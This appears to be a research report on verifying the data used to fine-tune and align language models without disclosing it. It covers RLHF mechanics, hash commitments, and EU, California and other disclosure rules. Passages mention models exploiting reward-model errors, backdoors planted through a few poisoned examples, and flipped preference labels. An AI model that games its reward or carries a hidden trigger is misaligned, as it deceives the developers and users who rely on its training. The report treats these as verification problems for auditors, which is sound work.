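# Verifying the data used to fine-tune and align language models without disclosing it

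## What are instruction and preference data, and what would it mean to verify them?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. In pre-training, its developer trains it to predict the next word across a vast body of writing, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of post-training uses two kinds of data. Instruction data are prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. Preference data are prompts with two or more answers and a judgement of which is better.

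Regulators increasingly ask what these datasets contain and how developers made them, but developers treat them as trade secrets. Verification without disclosure is meant to satisfy both sides. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the developer who checks a claim, tries to establish a fact about the data or the training that used it, without receiving the data.

### From raw model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows what post-training changes by giving two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was only pre-trained, completed it with George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments that read like web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then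 stopped.

In an invented example, an instruction record contains the prompt "My landlord is keeping my deposit over a scuff on the wall. Write a short, polite email asking for it back." The record pairs this prompt with a finished email for the model to copy, which begins "Dear Ms Ortiz, I moved out of Flat 4 on 30 June" and runs for another four sentences.

A preference record holds a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer is better. Suppose the prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" Answer A is "Yes, that's fine." Answer B warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interacts with some of these medicines, and suggests asking a pharmacist. The label is "B is better". As Lambert points out, the label only ranks the two answers against each other, and both may be wrong.

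Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the instruction data and usually comes first. The model reads the prompt and predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token in the record. If the next word in the email is "deposit" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss there is 1.61. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise this probability. At 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Pre-training uses the same calculation, but in SFT developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions.

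Writing ideal answers is slow and expensive, and for qualities like tone or tact there may be no single ideal answer to write. Comparing two answers is easier. This is the reason Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give for the next stage, in which the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on the preference data. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, a score. To connect scores with human choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a judge prefers B is

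P(B over A) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

Suppose the reward model gives the ibuprofen answers scores of 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B. Then exp(1.0) is 2.72, exp(2.0) is 7.39, and the probability that the judge picks B is 7.39 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 0.73. The label records that the judge picked B, so the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. Training widens the gap between the scores. At a gap of 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 11 and 12 would also give 0.73.

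A small change to such a record can do a lot of damage. Reversing the label without changing either answer lowers the model's probability for the recorded choice to 0.27 and raises the loss to 1.31. The training step then pushes the scores in the wrong direction, about 2.7 times as hard as it would have pushed them with the correct label. Someone who read only the answers would see no difference between the two records.

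In the last stage the developer returns to the main model, gives it fresh prompts, lets it write its own answers, has the reward model score them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though people often use the name for the reward model and this stage together. Left alone, the procedure goes wrong, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement and the main model can drift towards answers that exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. The quantity to maximise is

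average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. For a single answer the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the current model is four times as likely as the starting model to write answer B, and β is 0.1, the penalty takes 0.14 off B's reward of 2.0. With β at 1 it takes off 1.39. The finished weights thus depend on the preference data, but also on the starting model, on β and on the prompts in this last stage.

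Several variations are now common. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the preference pairs. AI feedback replaces the human judge with a language model, often one that works from written principles. Training on automatically checked tasks replaces the reward model with a program, such as one that compares an arithmetic answer with the known result or runs tests on code.

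The amount of data has grown, and the order of the stages is no longer fixed. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the three-stage recipe, used on the order of 10,000 instruction examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples (most of them synthetic), about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 checkable problems. According to Lambert, the leading commercial models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train specialist models first and then use them all to teach one final model. The "post-training dataset" of such a model is a collection of datasets, some of them created after training began. Even for InstructGPT's simpler recipe the record is incomplete, because OpenAI's paper does not document whether the 31,000 final-stage prompts overlapped with those of earlier stages.

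### Who makes the data, and why developers hide it

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its possible pairs, so one person's ranking of nine answers could yield 36 comparisons. For the early work behind Claude, Anthropic recruited mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had workers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. An industry of vendors has since developed around this work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce behind products like ChatGPT and Gemini as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people working extra hours on top of full-time jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Lambert outlines a smaller vendor contract that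 costs about half a million dollars and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and a fair share of the early batches thrown away.

Users also contribute data. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models on its website, and chat products now show some users two answers and ask which they prefer. Models are the other large source. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. He writes that synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones in instruction data. How much of the large developers' preference data comes from people and how much from models is not public.

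Developers disclose little else about their preference data. For *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the published documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for answers to ten questions. He found many of the answers in the early papers. OpenAI's 2022 paper reports the labellers' countries, ages and education, how the company screened them, and where the prompts came from, but he found nothing further on these points for GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons from its early project and has not stated the volume of its preference data since. For Google's Gemini, he could find neither the volume nor whether anyone filtered the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data together with the methods for collecting it.

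Commercial interest is a large part of why developers disclose so little. They regard human preference data as an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, even though academic studies find that synthetic preference data performs comparably. The commercial case for secrecy looks weaker for instruction answers that any customer of a strong model could generate. Choosing the prompts and filtering the data still take skill, though, and Chalkidis found that developers document these details least.

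The data can also contain personal information. A reader of the ibuprofen prompt learns that somebody takes blood pressure tablets, and the deposit email contains a name and an address. OpenAI filtered personal identifiers out of its InstructGPT prompts, but a filter can miss things, and health details can identify a person without a name. The workers' privacy is also at risk. In April 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that workers had sued Mercor, a data vendor valued at $10 billion, for "collecting and exposing personal data" (Bindley, 2026). Mercor's business also shows why developers worry about leaks between competitors. It sells training data and services, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes its plans to win Chinese model developers as clients.

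Contracts can prevent a developer from publishing even if it is willing to. Lambert notes that vendors' default terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing what it makes with the data.

Security is the last reason, and the evidence for it is more mixed. To collect preferences about harmful behaviour, Anthropic asked workers to provoke its models into harmful replies and then pick the worse one. These exchanges contain dangerous text, and an attacker could learn from them what the developer has already trained against. Giving auditors copies creates more opportunities for theft. Yet Anthropic published its early comparisons, including the harmful ones, so the danger evidently did not rule out release for the models of 2022. The argument is stronger for current models, whose safety training may involve more dangerous knowledge.

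### Four claims that "verified" can cover

Because developers rarely disclose the data, outsiders have mostly had to trust what they say about it. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers' documentation contained general and unverifiable claims about training data, especially for fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) described such claims as resting on trust and reputation, with customers and regulators assuming that a well-known company would not lie. However, a developer could falsify its report.

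Replacing trust with evidence means deciding first what the evidence should establish. "We have verified the training data" can stand for any of four claims:

1. The property claim: the dataset has the stated property, for example that it contains no health information or that paid adults wrote every answer.
2. The authenticity claim: the auditor saw the developer's real dataset, not a version tidied up for the occasion.
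3. The training claim: the developer trained this model on that dataset.
4. The exclusivity claim: the developer used nothing else.

Suppose a developer says its preference data contains no health information, and an auditor searches 200,000 records and finds none. The search may be accurate, but it doesn't support what a regulator would probably conclude from it, that the model was not trained on health information. The developer may have removed the ibuprofen question, and 3,000 like it, the night before. Even if the records are genuine, the developer may have trained the model on last year's version. And even if it used exactly these records, it may have added a batch of user conversations a week later.

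Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that showing a dataset contains no harmful or copyrighted material does not show that the model never trained on such material, because the developer may have used a different dataset from the one assessed. They distinguish assessment, which means finding out what data a model was trained on, from verification, which means checking whether a claim connecting a given dataset to a given model is true.

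Post-training data raises different difficulties for each of the four claims. Some properties, such as the presence of a telephone number or an insult, can be checked in the text. Others depend on how the record was made. The text does not show whether a nurse, a student or another model judged B the better answer, or what instructions the judge received. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. An auditor who had the complete training file but not those guidelines could not tell which rule a labeller had followed. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) therefore argues that disclosure rules should cover provenance and preprocessing as well as the raw text.

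The training claim is harder to verify for preference data because the main model may never see it. In RLHF, the preference pairs train a reward model, whose scores then shape the main model, so evidence has to cover both steps. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of preference data goes unused in final models, so purchase records are weak evidence of what a model learned from.

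A claim that a model was trained only on the declared data depends on the starting point. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would license data to developers, describes an obvious trick in which a developer trains first on a private collection and then on the trust's data. The trust would therefore need to know that the initial weights had not already been trained on private data. Post-training always begins from weights already trained on web text, so the claim can only cover training since a particular starting model, and the auditor needs a way to identify that model.

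Even a true exclusivity claim does not rule out that a model learned the content of excluded documents. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* calls data membership "an inherently fuzzy concept" and cites experiments in which language models reproduced passages although the training data contained none of the passages' original word sequences. The models had assembled the passages from fragments. Synthetic answers raise a similar doubt, because another model may have paraphrased a private document into an instruction record. The dataset would then contain the document's content but not the document itself.

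### Fixing a dataset without showing it

Hash functions, an old tool from cryptography, help with the authenticity claim, and several of the more ambitious methods depend on them. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short code of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even one letter, such as turning "A is better" into "B is better", gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 code, or to recover a file from its code if the file is hard to guess.

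A developer can therefore publish the code of its dataset today and keep the dataset private. If it later shows an auditor a file, the auditor can recompute the code and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the file is the one the developer fixed earlier. The published code is called a commitment. With a good commitment, the developer cannot change the content afterwards, and outsiders learn nothing about the content from the code.

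A hash alone does not provide the second property when records are predictable. A vendor that knows the ibuprofen prompt and both answers could hash the record once with each label and see which code matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the record before hashing and keep that number secret until revealing the record.

Hashing the whole dataset as one file has a practical drawback, since checking a single record would require the auditor to receive all of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each record separately, then hashes the codes in pairs, and repeats until one code is left. With four records and a hash function H, the tree looks like this:

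```
                 root = H(h12, h34)
                /                  \
       h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /        \              /        \
      h1          h2          h3          h4
      |           |           |           |
   record 1    record 2    record 3    record 4
```

The developer publishes only the root. If the auditor asks for record 3, the developer hands over the record, its random number, and the codes h4 and h12. The auditor hashes record 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. If they agree, record 3 was in the committed dataset at that position, and the auditor has learned nothing about the text of the other three records. For a dataset of a million records, the developer supplies only 20 codes, 640 bytes in all, alongside the record.

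Showing that a record is absent takes more work. The developer can sort the records before building the tree, so that showing two neighbouring entries proves that no record lies between them. This rules out an exact copy but would miss the same text with one comma moved.

A commitment can also fix a false dataset. A developer could commit to a clean file, let the auditor sample it, and train on another. The root also proves very little if the developer publishes it after the auditor has announced what it will look for. The root is useful as a common reference. If an inspection of the records, a zero-knowledge proof (one that establishes a statement about hidden data and reveals nothing more) and the evidence about training all refer to the same root, they concern the same data, and the developer cannot swap files between checks. A commitment can also fix the starting model for an exclusivity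 claim. Reuel and colleagues describe schemes in which the developer stores hashed snapshots of the weights during training, or a chip returns hashes of a computation's inputs and outputs while the contents stay private.

### The open problem

Reuel and colleagues' open research questions include how to verify that a model was or was not trained on a given dataset, and how to verify that a dataset has certain properties or excludes certain information. They approach the first question through "proof of training data", a concept defined in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In such a proof, a prover (here the developer) must convince a verifier that particular final weights are "the result of training on data D*", where D* is the dataset the developer declares. The paper also proposed a protocol for this, and Reuel and colleagues note three weaknesses in it.

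The protocol can miss small additions of harmful data, such as examples that plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. This is a serious problem for the exclusivity claim, because post-training sets are small compared with pre-training sets and a few thousand examples can visibly change a model's behaviour.

It also requires the developer to give the verifier its training data, weights and code. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* assumes that everyone trusts the verifier to keep these secure, and leaves confidentiality to later work. That may be tolerable if the verifier is a regulator with secure premises, but developers refuse to disclose this material to a customer, a foreign government or a court's expert.

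The definition does not apply where the data is not fully known before training starts, which Reuel and colleagues say is the case in online and reinforcement learning. SFT on a fixed file and training a reward model on a finished set of preferences both fit the definition. The last stage of RLHF does not, because the main model generates the answers it learns from during training, so the developer cannot commit to them in advance.

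## What do laws ask about this data, and what may developers keep secret?

The rules in the European Union, California, US federal purchasing and Japan rely on developers to describe their training data in words and rough figures. None requires a commitment to a dataset, a zero-knowledge proof or evidence that a particular training run took place. China's standards go further in setting numerical pass marks for random samples of the data. The other regimes differ in how much the developer's description must contain, who may read it and the penalties for a false one.

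### What EU developers keep on file

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, including those behind the well-known chatbots, since August 2025. Under Article 53, their developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models must also publish the summary, but they need not keep the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

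Annex XI (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*) sets the minimum contents of the documentation. Every developer has to record the type and provenance of its training data, the number of data points, and how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data. It also has to record how it checked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases, and explain what the model is "designed to optimise for". RLHF optimises a model for the scores of a reward model trained on preference data, so a full explanation would involve describing that data.

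The annex mentions alignment and fine-tuning only in the part for systemic-risk models, whose developers must describe in detail the measures they took to adapt the model. A smaller developer's preference data still counts as training data, but the developer can say less about how it used that data. The whole list applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the amount of detail required is open to argument.

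Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's *Model Documentation Form* turns the annex into fields with recommended lengths. Its drafters had preference data in mind, since the sample answer for the training process describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", or ten passes over the data. Another field covers how the developer obtained and selected its data, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data" and the models that generated synthetic examples. The recommended length is 300 words for all the training data, so the same answer has to cover the web crawl, who the labellers were and what instructions they followed.

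The figures are just as coarse. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the number of data points to two significant figures. The form's example is 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, or 15 trillion, which is rounded to the nearest trillion. A million preference pairs of 1,000 tokens each total a billion tokens, a thousandth of that rounding step. Unless the developer chose to count post-training data separately, it could double or discard a preference dataset of that size and the number on the form would almost certainly stay the same.

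Companies that build products on the model receive the data types, the broad categories of provenance and a general description of how the data was curated without having to ask. The AI Office and national authorities see their parts of the form only if the AI Office requests them. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and may cover only what is strictly necessary for the task.

In the form's authenticity field, developers who distribute their weights can enter a secure hash of the model, if one is available, and those who run the model as a service can enter its web address. The form has no similar field for the dataset, so an inspector who later receives a preference file would have no earlier hash to compare it with.

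### What the EU public sees

The public summary follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) settles one point that the Act left implicit: the summary covers every stage of training "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning". How much the developer must publish depends on where the data came from. The ibuprofen question, with its two answers and its label, could fall under any of these headings:

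| Origin of the record | Part of the template | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| A user typed the prompt into the developer's chatbot | User data | Yes or no, the kind of data, and a general description of the services that collected it |
| Another model wrote the answers or picked the better one | Synthetic data | The model's name if it is on the market; otherwise some information about it |
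| A contractor hired by the developer picked the better answer | Other sources | A narrative description, with no set level of detail |
| A data vendor sold the developer a ready-made dataset | Private data from third parties | The dataset's name if it is publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| The developer downloaded an open dataset | Public datasets | A name and link if the dataset is "large"; otherwise a general description |

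An open dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type (such as text) that the developer used. Preference datasets will rarely come near this threshold. For a developer that used a trillion tokens of public text, it would be 30 billion tokens, while Anthropic's 160,000 published comparisons would amount to perhaps 160 million. A developer could therefore train on the best-known open preference data without naming it.

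A single record may also have several origins, such as a prompt written by a user, two answers generated by a model and a label added by a contractor. Under the template's instructions, developers should report a dataset of such records once, under the most relevant heading, with an exception for synthetic data. AI feedback counts as synthetic data, but using a model to clean or enrich data does not. A developer that uses a model to discard weak instruction examples can therefore leave that model out of its report, even though the filtering determined which examples the new model learned to imitate.

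The summary gives the total amount of text in one of three bands (under a billion tokens, between a billion and 10 trillion, or more) but not the mix of sources. The Commission says these limits balance disclosure with trade secrets, and it deliberately protected "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". For post-training, this protects how developers choose prompts and filter data, the steps Chalkidis found they document least. For scraped web text, however, large developers must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken.

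A company that modifies another company's model heavily enough to become its legal provider summarises only the data it added and names the original model. Its summary may reveal more about post-training than OpenAI's or Google's, because it doesn't mix post-training data with pre-training data. Developers that keep training a released model must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary. Models released before August 2025 need no summary until August 2027.

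The Commission expects developers to fill in the template in good faith. The AI Office may check that they have done so correctly, but it will not check whether a developer used any specific work.

### Enforcement and confidentiality in the EU

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these rules on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 91 also lets it request the technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. A developer risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so its answers carry some weight even when nobody inspects the data.

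The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents developers before the office. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety obligations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal requests about copyright. Other questions concerned model theft and outside evaluators' access. None of the questions Euractiv described was about preference data, its labellers or their instructions.

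Where documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate the model itself, with outside experts if it wishes. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how. Access may include the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and change the system's state as it runs. It may extend to everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer does not learn what the evaluators tried.

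The regulation's list is open-ended but does not mention training data. The developer must give access to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs, but it is arguable whether a file of preference pairs is one of them. Article 91 looks like the easier route to a dataset, since it covers any information necessary for assessing compliance. The Commission would then have to explain why a description was not enough.

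The EU protects secrets mainly by limiting who reads them, though the regulator may see a great deal. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to respect trade secrets, request only data that are strictly necessary, and keep those data secure. The July regulation extends these duties to outside experts, who must also declare their interests. The Commission considers any contract an expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert's appointment.

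Confidentiality is harder to protect once the European Commission moves towards a fine, because the accused developer has a right to see the file, which may hold a data vendor's or a competitor's documents. The Commission therefore shows the unredacted file to a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass the contents on to their client. It can tell companies whose documents are in the file to mark each secret, justify the claim and supply a redacted version. If they don't, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. It can also disclose a genuine secret if an overriding interest justifies it, after giving the owner at least a week to object.

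Under this arrangement, the Commission acts as the trusted verifier that *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* assumes. The Act does not give that role to a customer or a rival country's regulator.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, relies entirely on publication. Anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, even for free, must first post a "high-level summary" of its training data on their own website. The law covers systems released as far back as January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies. It exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

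The statute counts fine-tuning as training. It also counts a company as a developer if the company substantially modifies someone else's system, for example by fine-tuning that materially changes what the system can do. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) therefore advises companies to find out whether they are developers and to audit where their data came from. A bank that fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand instruction examples for a public chatbot could have to provide a summary of those examples.

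The summary has to cover 12 topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points, which for labelled data means the types of labels
5. whether the datasets contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
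7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified them, and why
10. the period of collection, and whether it continues
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether development involved synthetic data

Several of these requirements cover central features of post-training data. For the ibuprofen pair, a developer would have to disclose that the labels rank one answer above another, whether it used synthetic data and, if the prompt came from an identifiable user, that the data include personal information. It would not have to disclose how many of the labels came from people, what those people knew about medicine or which instructions they followed.

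Developers have interpreted "high-level" loosely. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, with collection beginning around 2018. Because the disclosure pools the systems, a reader cannot tell whether user conversations went into a particular model, or whether human trainers wrote answers, ranked them or did both. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, also named broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) complains that OpenAI does not explicitly tell copyright holders whether it used their work, or say whether it captured private information. He argues that even a full inventory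 would not explain why a developer included something. This objection is especially strong for preference data, because much of that explanation lies in the labelling instructions.

AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. An analysis for the state legislature identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it, and the state's Justice Department has requested money for that work. AB 2013 gives officials no confidential way to examine the data behind a summary. It also has no exception for trade secrets, and the only protection for them in the text is the vague requirement that the summary be "high-level".

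### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and described datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". In January 2026 it asked the federal district court to block enforcement while the case continued.

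The trade-secret argument starts from the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. US courts treat trade secrets as property, and publication destroys them. xAI argues that if the state forces a developer to publish valuable facts about its data, the state has taken property without paying for it. The company adds that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replies that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

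xAI's other main argument concerns speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Few laws survive that test. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, for which the test is easier. Its July brief, which MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes, argued that the information helps consumers choose between models and called it "classic commercial speech". xAI also contends that the law is too vague for a developer to know what would satisfy it.

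District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in an order dated 4 March 2026. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial public interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and criticised its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Loring (2026), a lawyer at the firm Jones Walker, stresses that the judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional.

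xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), its May brief argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which the district court itself had acknowledged was insufficient. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, filed a brief for the other side in July. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems, and that disclosure laws can help users make informed decisions.

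The judges heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI had found no decision as of 28 November. The law remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it for xAI while the case continues.

Judge Forrest's question raises the main difficulty. xAI's trade-secret claim looks weak against the summaries that developers have published, because competitors learn little from the words "human trainers". The claim would be stronger if California read "sources or owners" to mean the name of every vendor behind every preference dataset, because rivals would then learn where to buy similar data. The statute's wording could require those names or only a general description. xAI has also made its task harder by arguing in general terms, since a company can show a judge a specific secret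 under seal without publishing it.

California's argument also has a weak point. The state says the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from, but LawAI, a research institute, observes that the statute does not require any reporting on bias. LawAI is more concerned about *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that lets states require factual disclosures from businesses under a lenient test. xAI wants to limit the decision to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI warns that this would endanger other AI transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with ordinary disclosure rules in finance and elsewhere. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that other legal experts share this worry, and that such a ruling could come even if xAI eventually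 loses.

### US federal purchasing and Japan's code

In July 2025, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model's answers should be accurate and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", its developer must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

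The neutrality principle mostly concerns post-training. If a developer built in a political slant, the evidence would probably be in its instruction data, its preference labels or the guidelines for its labellers. The order does not direct buyers to examine these materials. Vendors may instead show compliance by providing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), specifications, evaluations or other documents. The order also directs officials to avoid requiring model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable, and vendors will surely argue that such sensitive data includes their preference data.

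The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing guidance in memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025. The basic package is an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way for them to report bad answers. Agencies that want more can ask about activities in pre-training and post-training, and the vendor has to show its answers only to the agency. If a vendor breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The principle forbids developers from intentionally making a model's answers lean one way. An agency can test whether the answers lean, but it has far less evidence for judging whether the developer intended it.

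Japan chose a voluntary approach. According to Brinsa (2026), in *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title*, Japan asks developers in its Principles Code of 25 August 2026 to publish an overview of their models' architecture, training methods, categories of data and collection practices, or explain publicly why they won't. A rights holder preparing legal action can ask whether a developer trained on material from a particular web address, and a user who finds that an output resembles an existing work can ask something similar. Developers may limit their answers to protect confidential information. Asking about a web address works much better for scraped text than for post-training data, since an answer written by a contractor usually has no web address. Brinsa expects the companies with the cleanest records to be the ones that sign up.

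### What an outsider can check in these filings

Without access to the data, anyone can check whether a summary exists, whether it appeared before the release and whether it covers all the required topics. Missing forms prompted some of the EU's first requests. Filings can also contradict each other. If a developer ticks "no" for user data in its EU summary but lists information from users on its California page, it should explain the discrepancy, which may have an innocent cause, such as different training for the two markets.

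When a developer reports that its data contains personal information, an outsider can reasonably believe it because the admission is inconvenient for the developer. A denial is less credible because nothing in the filing supports it. No number of summaries could prove the denial true, although a single leaked record could disprove it.

| Statement in a filing | What an outsider can check without the data | What rests on the developer's word |
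|---|---|---|
| User conversations went into training | The privacy terms and the developer's other filings | A "no", and the share of the data that came from users |
| A named model produced the synthetic data | That the model exists and, in the EU, has its own summary | That no other model contributed |
| People judged the preference pairs | Accounts from workers or vendors, if any come forward | Who judged, how many pairs, and under which instructions |
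| The data contain no personal information | Nothing, unless a record leaks | The whole statement |
| The developer filtered out illegal content | Whether the model readily produces such content | What the filter removed and what it missed |

An implausible disclosure can still expose a developer. In a copyright case, Meta disclosed training on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were only nine. The plaintiffs noticed the gap because magazines come out on a known schedule. Preference data have no such schedule, so a developer that reported 50,000 comparisons when it had used 500,000 would raise no suspicion. Insiders may be the best source of evidence of such underreporting, and the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers.

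A regulator that obtains the dataset must still check that it is the one used in training. The EU's July regulation requires a qualified electronic signature on documents that developers send to the Commission, which identifies the sender and reveals any later changes to the file. However, the signature cannot reveal changes made before the filing, which may come a year after training ended. To close that gap, the documentation form could include the dataset's Merkle root alongside the model's hash, and the developer would have to submit the root before training began.

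## Which properties of this data can be measured?

Suppose an auditor can read the real dataset, and nobody disputes that the developer trained on it. The auditor then only has to check whether the data has the claimed property. How hard that is depends on which of four kinds of property the rule covers.

| Kind of property | Example of a rule | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A count over items | At most 1% of the records contain health information | A search of the records, corrected for the search tool's own mistakes |
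| The absence of an item | No record contains this person's telephone number | A comparison of every record with an exact list; for vaguer targets, nothing settles it completely |
| A pattern in the labels | The judgements do not reward flattery | A statistical comparison of the chosen and rejected answers |
| A fact about the process | The workers consented, and a second person reviewed each label | Records made at the time, preferably by someone other than the developer |

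### Counting with an imperfect classifier

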